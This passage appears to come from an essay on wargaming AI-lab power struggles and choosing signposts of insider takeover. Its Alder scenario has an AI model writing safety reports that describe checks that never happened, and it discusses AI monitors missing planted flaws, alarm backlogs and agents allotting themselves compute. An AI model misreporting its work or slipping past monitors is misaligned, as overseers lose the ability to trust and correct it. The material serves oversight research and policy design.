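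In March they decide to start using the model at once, but move twenty engineers to checking every safety report it writes. By late April the engineers have found three reports that describe checks that never took place. The team takes the model off safety work and starts the seven-week repair. In mid-June the repaired model begins training a successor, and Alder's lead has shrunk from six months to about five.

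In the second run, a different group of six plays the factions, and each player sees only one sheet. The chief executive gives the same order in March. The head of research, who wants the successor by June, moves only four engineers and doesn't mention it. Four engineers can check one report in five. If three reports are false, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. The facilitator rolls a die, counting four or more as a catch, and gets a two, so the false reports go undetected.

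In April the player for the model truthfully writes in the weekly summary that engineers have found no errors in the reports they checked. The training manager passes this on, and the chief executive assumes that engineers have checked every report. The engineer asks the training manager about the missing check, and the manager says to log it and wait.

By June a successor with the same fault is ready, and the chief executive approves it for internal use. The engineer has kept a copy of the records and takes it to the director.

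The director can't block the deployment but can call a vote to dismiss the chief executive. Alder has five directors, including the chief executive, who may not vote on this. Dismissal needs three votes, so the player has to win over two of the other three directors, whom the facilitator plays. Each of them supports dismissal on a roll of three or more if they have seen documents, but only on a five or six if they have just the engineer's word.

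With documents, each director has a two-thirds chance of agreeing, and the chance that at least two agree is 20 in 27, or 74 per cent. Without documents, the chance is 7 in 27, or 26 per cent. The engineer's decision to copy the records in April therefore matters more than anything the director says in June. In this run the facilitator rolls a five, a three and a one, and the chief executive loses the job, but the faulty successor model has been at work since that morning.

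The two runs began with the same order and diverged when the head of research, who had no formal say over the model's use, moved four engineers instead of twenty. A useful third run would keep everything else the same and require the head of safety to count the hand checks each month. In April, that count would probably reveal the shortage of engineers.

Factions don't always make the outcome worse. If the lab, played as a unit, had decided in March to hide the fault, all six players would have shared in the decision, and nobody could have leaked it or resigned over it. A game without factions leaves out these checks as well as the quarrels.

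The debrief deserves as much time as a turn. Avin and colleagues end their games by revealing hidden information and recording any objections to how the facilitator resolved players' actions. In the Alder game, players could also write down what they believed at the end of each turn before seeing each other's sheets. The chief executive's note for April would show that a true sentence led to the false belief.

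### Players who don't know the job

Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what an American president wants and can do, but not of what a technology company's chief executive or head of AI does. Players who don't know a job may fall back on a stereotype, and a game about a lab's factions has more unfamiliar jobs than one about governments.

RAND avoids some of this by choosing participants for their careers. Two of the four groups that Smith and colleagues describe included current or former senior officials who played posts they knew first-hand. A lab game could recruit former lab employees in the same way. Some people at labs already have practice. The *Intelligence Rising* page from CSER, the Cambridge research centre that helped develop the game, mentions sessions at leading AI laboratories.

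If only one former employee is available, that person may be more useful as an adviser to everyone than as one of the six players. However, former employees may reproduce the company they left instead of the one described in the scenario. A practice turn about something dull, such as next month's computing budget, helps players learn what they can do before anything important depends on it.

### When the facilitator decides the ending

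In the loosely structured games that Avin and colleagues ran first, outcomes depended heavily on the facilitator's view of how the world works. More rules reduce this problem but don't remove it. The three people who facilitated Intelligence Rising's 43 games also designed the game and wrote the analysis. They sometimes differed over how to resolve a government takeover or how safe an advanced AI system was. They also learned from each other's games, so similar stories across the 43 games can't be counted as independent findings.

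Facilitators are more likely to judge a move badly when it surprises them. In one game, Alphabet broke an American-led agreement by pursuing forbidden research. The facilitator later wrote that he should have used dice to decide whether the company could keep its work secret, but the move had caught him off guard.

An AI adjudicator isn't neutral either. In one of Johnson and colleagues' simulations, it named Anthropic's Dario Amodei the overall winner because he had concentrated on recruiting OpenAI's staff. Judging power by who recruits the staff is reasonable, but a judge focused on who ran OpenAI would have picked someone else.

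The designer's choices before the game matter just as much. At Alder, the engineer starts with evidence of a missing check. But if only three engineers are left near the checks, and each has a 2 per cent chance of noticing in any month, as before, the chance that at least one notices within three months is about 17 per cent. The example shows what might happen if somebody notices, and leaves out the roughly five cases in six where nobody does.

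The facilitator can restore that uncertainty by secretly rolling a die before the first turn and giving the engineer the missing check only on a six. If 30 engineers work near the checks, the chance is about 84 per cent, so the engineer should get it on any roll except a one. For unanticipated rulings, the facilitator and an assistant can each write down a probability before they confer. If one writes 20 per cent and the other 70, the facilitator should tell the players in the debrief, because the ending may depend mostly on whose estimate was used for the roll.

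### Too many roles

Each new role adds a player's decisions and a possible private conversation with every other player. Six players can form 15 pairs, 12 can form 66, and 40 can form 780. No facilitator can follow 780 conversations, so private deals start to contradict each other and the facilitator has to improvise.

Some roles also leave their players with nothing to do. Phoenix dropped the European Union from The Endgame after this happened to its players. The three people playing the public were anxious for two rounds and then launched something like a coup against the American government, which the game never resolved. In early experiments with Intelligence Rising, teams that neither had advanced AI nor governed those who did rarely affected the outcome.

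At Alder, players cast as a communications chief or an investor would be hard to keep busy. The facilitator can play these roles until one of the six players asks for something only they can provide. If that happens in several runs, it is worth giving that role its own player. The designer can make room by combining two of the existing six roles, but should not merge the person who gives an order with the person who carries it out.

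### A few games are not a probability

Sam Altman returned to OpenAI in four of the 20 simulations. Johnson and colleagues say this illustrates how unlikely the real outcome was. Even taken at face value, four in 20 is consistent with a true rate of about 8 to 42 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

That range accounts for chance within the simulation, but not for whether the simulation resembles OpenAI. Every agent wanted either control or personal advantage, although the real directors had a duty to the organisation's mission. The agents represented leading figures, but much of the pressure in 2023 came from ordinary staff. Changing the agents' goals or whom they represent could move the result well outside the range.

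Altman did return, and that is the only real outcome we have to compare with the simulation. A simulation in which he returned in 16 of 20 runs would have given that outcome four times as much probability as this one did. The result is therefore, if anything, slight evidence against the simulation, not evidence that the real events were a fluke.

Comparing two versions of a game needs more runs than most people can organise. Each run of Alder needs six new people, because anyone who has played either version already knows the secrets. Suppose ten groups play, five as a unit and five as factions, and four of the unit runs but only one of the faction runs end with the faulty model repaired. Even if the two versions were equivalent, at least four of the five repairs would fall among the unit runs about 10 per cent of the time by chance (26 of the 252 ways to distribute five repairs among ten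 runs).

That experiment would need 60 players, plus ten people to play the model, and would still leave real doubt. But one run is enough to show that a head of research can defeat an order by moving four engineers instead of twenty. A writer can use that tactic in a scenario without claiming to know how often it would happen.

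## Choosing signposts and updating on them

In April 2029 an outsider could not tell the two versions of Alder apart, because neither had released anything. People watching real labs have the same difficulty. They can reduce it with signposts, which are observations chosen in advance because they are more likely in one scenario than in another. If a scenario includes a list of signposts, readers can check a year later whether events are moving towards it.

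### What makes a signpost useful

A useful signpost is visible from outside the company. The most important event in a scenario may be that the chief executive stops listening to the head of safety, but outsiders might never hear about it. If the head of safety leaves and nobody replaces them within three months, that is a weaker sign of the same thing, but one that journalists can check.

The writer has to define each signpost before the event, with a number where possible. If the signpost is only "fewer people have access to the best model", a reader who already expects a power grab will count a drop from 3,000 people to 2,500 as evidence of one. A threshold of 50 people prevents this.

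A signpost must also be much more likely in one scenario than in the others. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two financial executives to its board. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* reports that the company was preparing for a possible stock-market listing and that one of them would chair the audit committee. The appointments are almost no evidence for or against a scenario in which Sam Altman fills the board with allies, because any company planning to list wants directors who understand finance, whoever controls it.

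Facts that readers already know belong in their starting estimate, and only a later change in a signpost is new evidence. For example, Anthropic's founders have held their special voting share since before the listing, so a reader who allowed for it when setting a probability shouldn't count it again.

### Ten signposts for control inside a lab

The thresholds below are invented, and a writer should adjust them to the size of the company. The readings are for late November 2026.

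| Group | Signpost | Where to look | Present reading | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Founders or managers gain a vote or veto that another body held | Company filings | Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of general votes, and its trust can elect a board majority (Financial Express) | Protection against a hostile buyer |
| Authority | Two or more directors leave within six months of opposing the chief executive | Company announcements | Most of the directors who dismissed Altman left in November 2023 (Stokel-Walker) | The two sides no longer trusted each other |
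| Authority | Another executive joins the committee that picks directors or the one that oversees safety | Company filings | Anthropic's president sits on its nominating committee, under an exemption from stock-exchange rules (The Standard) | A founder knows the company's mission well |
| Access | For three months, fewer than 50 people may use the best model | Reports to regulators; staff | No standard reporting | The model is dangerous or has not passed its tests |
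| Access | A senior executive uses the best model without logs that anyone else can review | Auditors; whistleblowers | Not public | Private legal or personnel matters |
| Knowledge | A finished model goes unannounced for more than six months | Outside reviews; later release notes | Three to just over four months for one Anthropic model, as of 5 November | Long safety tests, or too few chips to serve customers |
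| Knowledge | A company reports a serious incident more than 30 days after learning of it | Regulators; victims | The US government heard about one June incident 10 to 15 weeks later, but the date the developer learned of it is not public | Investigators needed time to confirm what happened |
| Knowledge | A quarter of the safety staff leave within six months | Public statements; professional profiles | One widely reported resignation at Anthropic in September | Better offers elsewhere, or shares that staff can now sell |
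| Delegation | The usual time from an AI monitor's alarm to a fix doubles | Company reports | Just under three hours in one OpenAI incident (Pistillo and colleagues) | A stricter monitor raises more false alarms |
| Delegation | An AI agent makes a decision that the company had reserved for people | Incident reports | Anthropic has not said which decisions it would reserve | A badly written permission, corrected the same day |

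The authority signposts are the easiest to check because a listed company has to file documents about its votes and directors. But these signposts mostly show who holds formal authority. In November 2023, effective control of OpenAI moved from the board to Altman and his supporters within days, before anyone changed the rules.

The access signposts would be the most informative, but outsiders can rarely see them. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose how many staff can use internal models, how senior those staff are, whether some groups have more access than others, and whether the company logs their use. Even confidential disclosure to a regulator would help, because the regulator could notice a change.

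A list of signposts should include observations that would lower a reader's estimate, because a list of only alarming signs can only raise it. In July 2026, for example, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement about the pace of AI development. This would be surprising if staff were too frightened or too loyal to speak.

### What Apollo wants companies to report

Many figures that companies publish about automation are poor signposts. Anthropic's AI model already writes more than 90 per cent of the code merged there, so this figure can hardly rise further, whatever happens to control. Pistillo and colleagues think most measures of the quantity of AI work have this problem or soon will. To illustrate the scale, they report that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on a mathematical problem, the Navier–Stokes equations, and that the agents generated roughly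 as much text as a person could read in 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading.

The Apollo team proposes measuring whether people can still review the work and make the decisions. It wants the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to turn these measures into a reporting standard, with independent checks on what companies report.

**Missed flaws.** A company would report the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both its AI monitors and its human reviewers. Suppose the monitors miss 20 of 100 flaws and the reviewers catch 5 of those 20. If the reviewers also wrongly dismiss 10 of the monitors' 80 correct alarms, 25 flaws get through. Counting only the flaws the monitors missed would give 20 and leave out the reviewers' mistakes.

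Other industries already test their staff on cases with known answers. American airport screeners see images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray machines, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose contents the examiners know. Apollo has tested AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review the monitors' alarms.

The number of planted flaws matters as well as the percentage missed. A company that plants 20 flaws and misses none could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 300 planted flaws and no misses, the limit falls to about 1 per cent.

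The **time from action to fix** is the sum of three delays: from an agent's action to the monitor's alarm, from the alarm to human review, and from review to a fix. Anthropic reports that people almost always review a transcript within a week of the agent producing it, but that figure doesn't include the time taken to fix the problem.

Pistillo and colleagues are particularly interested in sudden increases. If an incident produced 5,000 alarms and people could review only 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks. Reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency, but the agents could keep acting in the meantime. A government that saw the delay growing might intervene.

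**The computing power that agents may allot themselves** determines how far they can pursue their own experiments. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that even the world's most brilliant people, with a hundredth of a leading lab's computing power, would probably make less progress than the lab does today. A company should report how much computing power a group of agents may allot itself, as well as how much one agent may. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at a time. If each could use one chip without asking permission, a coordinated group could use about 30,000 chips.

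The company would list the decisions that only people may authorise, and report every case in which an AI agent authorised one anyway. To show that people check proposals before approving them, it would also report how often they reject proposals that contain a planted flaw. If they reject few of these, they are probably approving whatever the agents suggest.

The team would also have companies report how autonomously AI performs each type of research task and identify any line of research in which AI leads every task.

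### Davidson's indicators

Davidson's list is mostly about the world around the lab. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a podcast interview, he was asked what to track to see whether a coup was becoming more likely. He said he had no amazing answer, and suggested:

- the gap in capabilities between the leading labs, and between them and open-source developers;
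- how far companies share their capabilities with the public or with several trusted institutions, such as political parties and different parts of government;
- the revenue and value of individual AI companies;
- how much work governments and armed forces have given to AI systems, and how well safeguards stop those systems from breaking the law or helping someone seize power;
- how much the public, courts and Congress know about the use of dangerous capabilities, such as weapons design, by companies and the executive branch;
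- the usual measures of democratic health, including fair elections, a free press, censorship and surveillance.

Most of Davidson's indicators are conditions that would make a takeover easier, and they could all get worse without anyone attempting one. A lab might be two years ahead of its rivals and very rich, yet have a chief executive who accepts every limit the board sets. The indicators are therefore mainly useful for setting the starting probability, and the signposts in the table for changing it.

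Automation is the hardest of Davidson's indicators to interpret. He hopes that AI systems built to obey the law and report suspicious requests would be harder to intimidate than human staff. The same amount of automation could therefore make a coup easier or harder, depending on whom the systems obey.

His estimate for a coup in the United States was again about 10 per cent, this time within 30 years, compared with about 2 per cent based on political trends alone. Much of his worry came from expecting rapid AI progress while companies and the president faced few constraints, rather than from the current state of the indicators. Someone who shares that view shouldn't be greatly reassured if most indicators look normal today.

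### Updating with numbers

Suppose a reader gives a 5 per cent probability to a scenario in which a chief executive secretly takes control of a lab from its board. Two signs then appear. An auditor reports that nobody logs the chief executive's use of the best model, and the head of safety leaves without a replacement.

Each sign's strength is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it if the scenario is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the scenario is false. The percentages here are invented.

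| Sign | If the scenario is true | If it is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody logs the chief executive's use | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| The head of safety leaves | 40% | 20% | 2 |

The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19, and the reader multiplies these by the ratio for each sign:

new odds = old odds × first ratio × second ratio

This gives 1 × 3 × 2 = 6, so the new odds are 6 to 19. The probability is 6 ÷ (6 + 19), or 24 per cent.

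But multiplying both ratios is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that the first does not change how likely the second is, whether the scenario is true or false. Suppose the head of safety resigned because of the missing logs. Once the reader knows about the logs, the probability of the resignation is perhaps 60 per cent if the scenario is true and 50 per cent if it is false. Its ratio falls to 1.2, so the odds become 3.6 to 19 and the probability of the scenario is 16 per cent.

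A board that had agreed to order an outside investigation at 20 per cent would act on the first result but not the second. Before multiplying, it should therefore ask how surprising the second sign would be to someone who already knew about the first. A common case is five newspaper articles based on the same leaked memo, which together are worth little more than one.

The absence of a sign is also evidence. If the auditor looks for unlogged use and finds none, the likelihood ratio is 70 ÷ 90, or about 0.78, and the original probability of 5 per cent falls to about 4 per cent. The change is small because the sign was unlikely to appear even if the scenario was true.

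These ratios are judgements, since there is no record of past AI takeovers to count. If the first ratio could be between 1.5 and 6 and the second is 1.2, the result could range from 9 to 27 per cent. It helps to estimate the two percentages separately instead of guessing their ratio, and to ask someone who favours the innocent explanation for the second.

### False alarms

Restricted access is the signpost most likely to mislead. A chief executive planning a takeover would restrict access to a powerful model, but so would a careful company with a dangerous one, such as Anthropic with Mythos Preview. If restriction is 80 per cent likely in the first case and 60 per cent likely in the second, the likelihood ratio is only 1.3, and observing it raises a 5 per cent probability of a planned takeover to less than 7 per cent.

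A signpost is stronger when it includes details that the innocent explanation doesn't predict. Protecting the public from hackers is a reason to keep a model away from customers, but not to let the chief executive alone choose who uses it or to hide the logs from the board. If restricted access with both of those features is 40 per cent likely in the takeover scenario and 5 per cent likely otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 8. Seeing it would then raise the same 5 per cent prior probability of a takeover to about 30 per cent.

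A reader also has to compare a sign against every other scenario, not only the reassuring one. Suppose the sign is that fewer than 50 people can use the best model. This might be 60 per cent likely if a chief executive has taken control and 10 per cent likely in an ordinary company, which suggests a ratio of 6. But it might be 80 per cent likely if the government has absorbed the lab. If state absorption accounts for a fifth of the probability of the alternatives, and an ordinary company for the rest, the sign is 24 per cent likely without a takeover by the chief executive (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10). The ratio is then 60 ÷ 24, or 2.5.

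Longer lists of signs produce more false alarms. If each of ten independent signs has a 10 per cent chance of appearing for innocent reasons in a given year, the chance that at least one will appear is 65 per cent, and the chance of two or more is 26 per cent. Someone who follows five companies will see innocent signs nearly every year. A single weak sign therefore justifies asking the company a question, but rarely anything more.

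### When companies know what outsiders are watching

Once a measure affects a company's reputation, managers have a reason to improve it by the easiest means available. The average time from alarm to fix is one example. Suppose people handle 100 alarms a week and resolve each one in 20 hours. The company then lets AI agents resolve 80 of them in a minute each. The average falls to about four hours, although people are no faster and now review a fifth as many alarms. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report separately the alarms that AI agents resolve without human review.

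Both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues think tests with planted flaws probably overstate how much a company catches in normal work, even when no one is dishonest.

The number of people with access is also easy to keep high. A company could truthfully report that 3,000 employees may use its best model even if one executive's projects receive most of the computing power. On AXRP, Davidson suggested monitoring how people use large amounts of computing power inside companies and government. He worried more about approved uses than unauthorised ones, because a leader planning a coup could approve their own project.

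Outsiders often can't check the figures. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including the company's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. In assessing the same report, METR also questioned how Anthropic had framed a staff survey and how detailed its questions were. A survey result may change because the questions were reworded.

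Concealment can remove a signpost's value entirely. In the earlier example, the chief executive's unlogged use was 30 per cent likely if the takeover scenario was true and 10 per cent likely if it was false. If a chief executive who is taking control hides two-thirds of such cases and an innocent one hides none, outsiders will see the sign 10 per cent of the time either way. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, so they should ignore it. The signpost works only if someone the chief executive doesn't control can inspect the logs.

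It helps to pair each figure the company reports with one it can't easily influence. A regulator could compare reported incidents with complaints from victims, or the official number of users with confidential staff interviews. Some details of a check can also stay secret. Employees may know that auditors will examine ten training decisions this year without knowing which ten.

### Signs that come too late

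In the podcast interview, Davidson said he expected the danger of an AI-enabled coup to arise and be resolved within a single four-year period, with no election in between. In one possible sequence, AI research is automated in three years, a few people control superintelligent systems a year later, and a takeover follows within another year. He thought nobody could rule this out, though he was not forecasting it. Military robots loyal to one person would be a signpost that strongly favors one scenario, but by the time anyone saw them, it might be too late to act.

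A sign comes early enough if the time before it occurs, the delay before outsiders see it, and the time they need to respond add up to less than the length of the scenario. Suppose a chief executive needs 18 months to take power. A sign that occurs six months in and first appears in a quarterly report could be visible after nine months. An audit that takes two months would finish in time. A new law that takes a year would come three months too late, so a government can rely on this sign only if it already has the legal power to respond when the sign appears.

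A sudden backlog of alarms poses a similar problem. It may last only a few days, so a quarterly average could hide it until long after the incident. Officials could stop anything only if companies told the government within hours. Slower signs, such as a gradual fall in the number of proposals that people reject, suit a quarterly report better.

In the closed version of Alder, the manager last refused a training run in November 2028. If the company had to report refusals every quarter, regulators would see in April 2029 that there had been none since November. That would give them about two months' warning before the faulty successor went into use in June, whereas the false safety reports reach them only in July.

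Four months without a refusal could also mean that the agents' proposals were good. If the April report also showed that the manager had approved nine out of ten proposals with planted flaws, that explanation would be much harder to believe, and regulators would have a reason to send someone to Alder before June.
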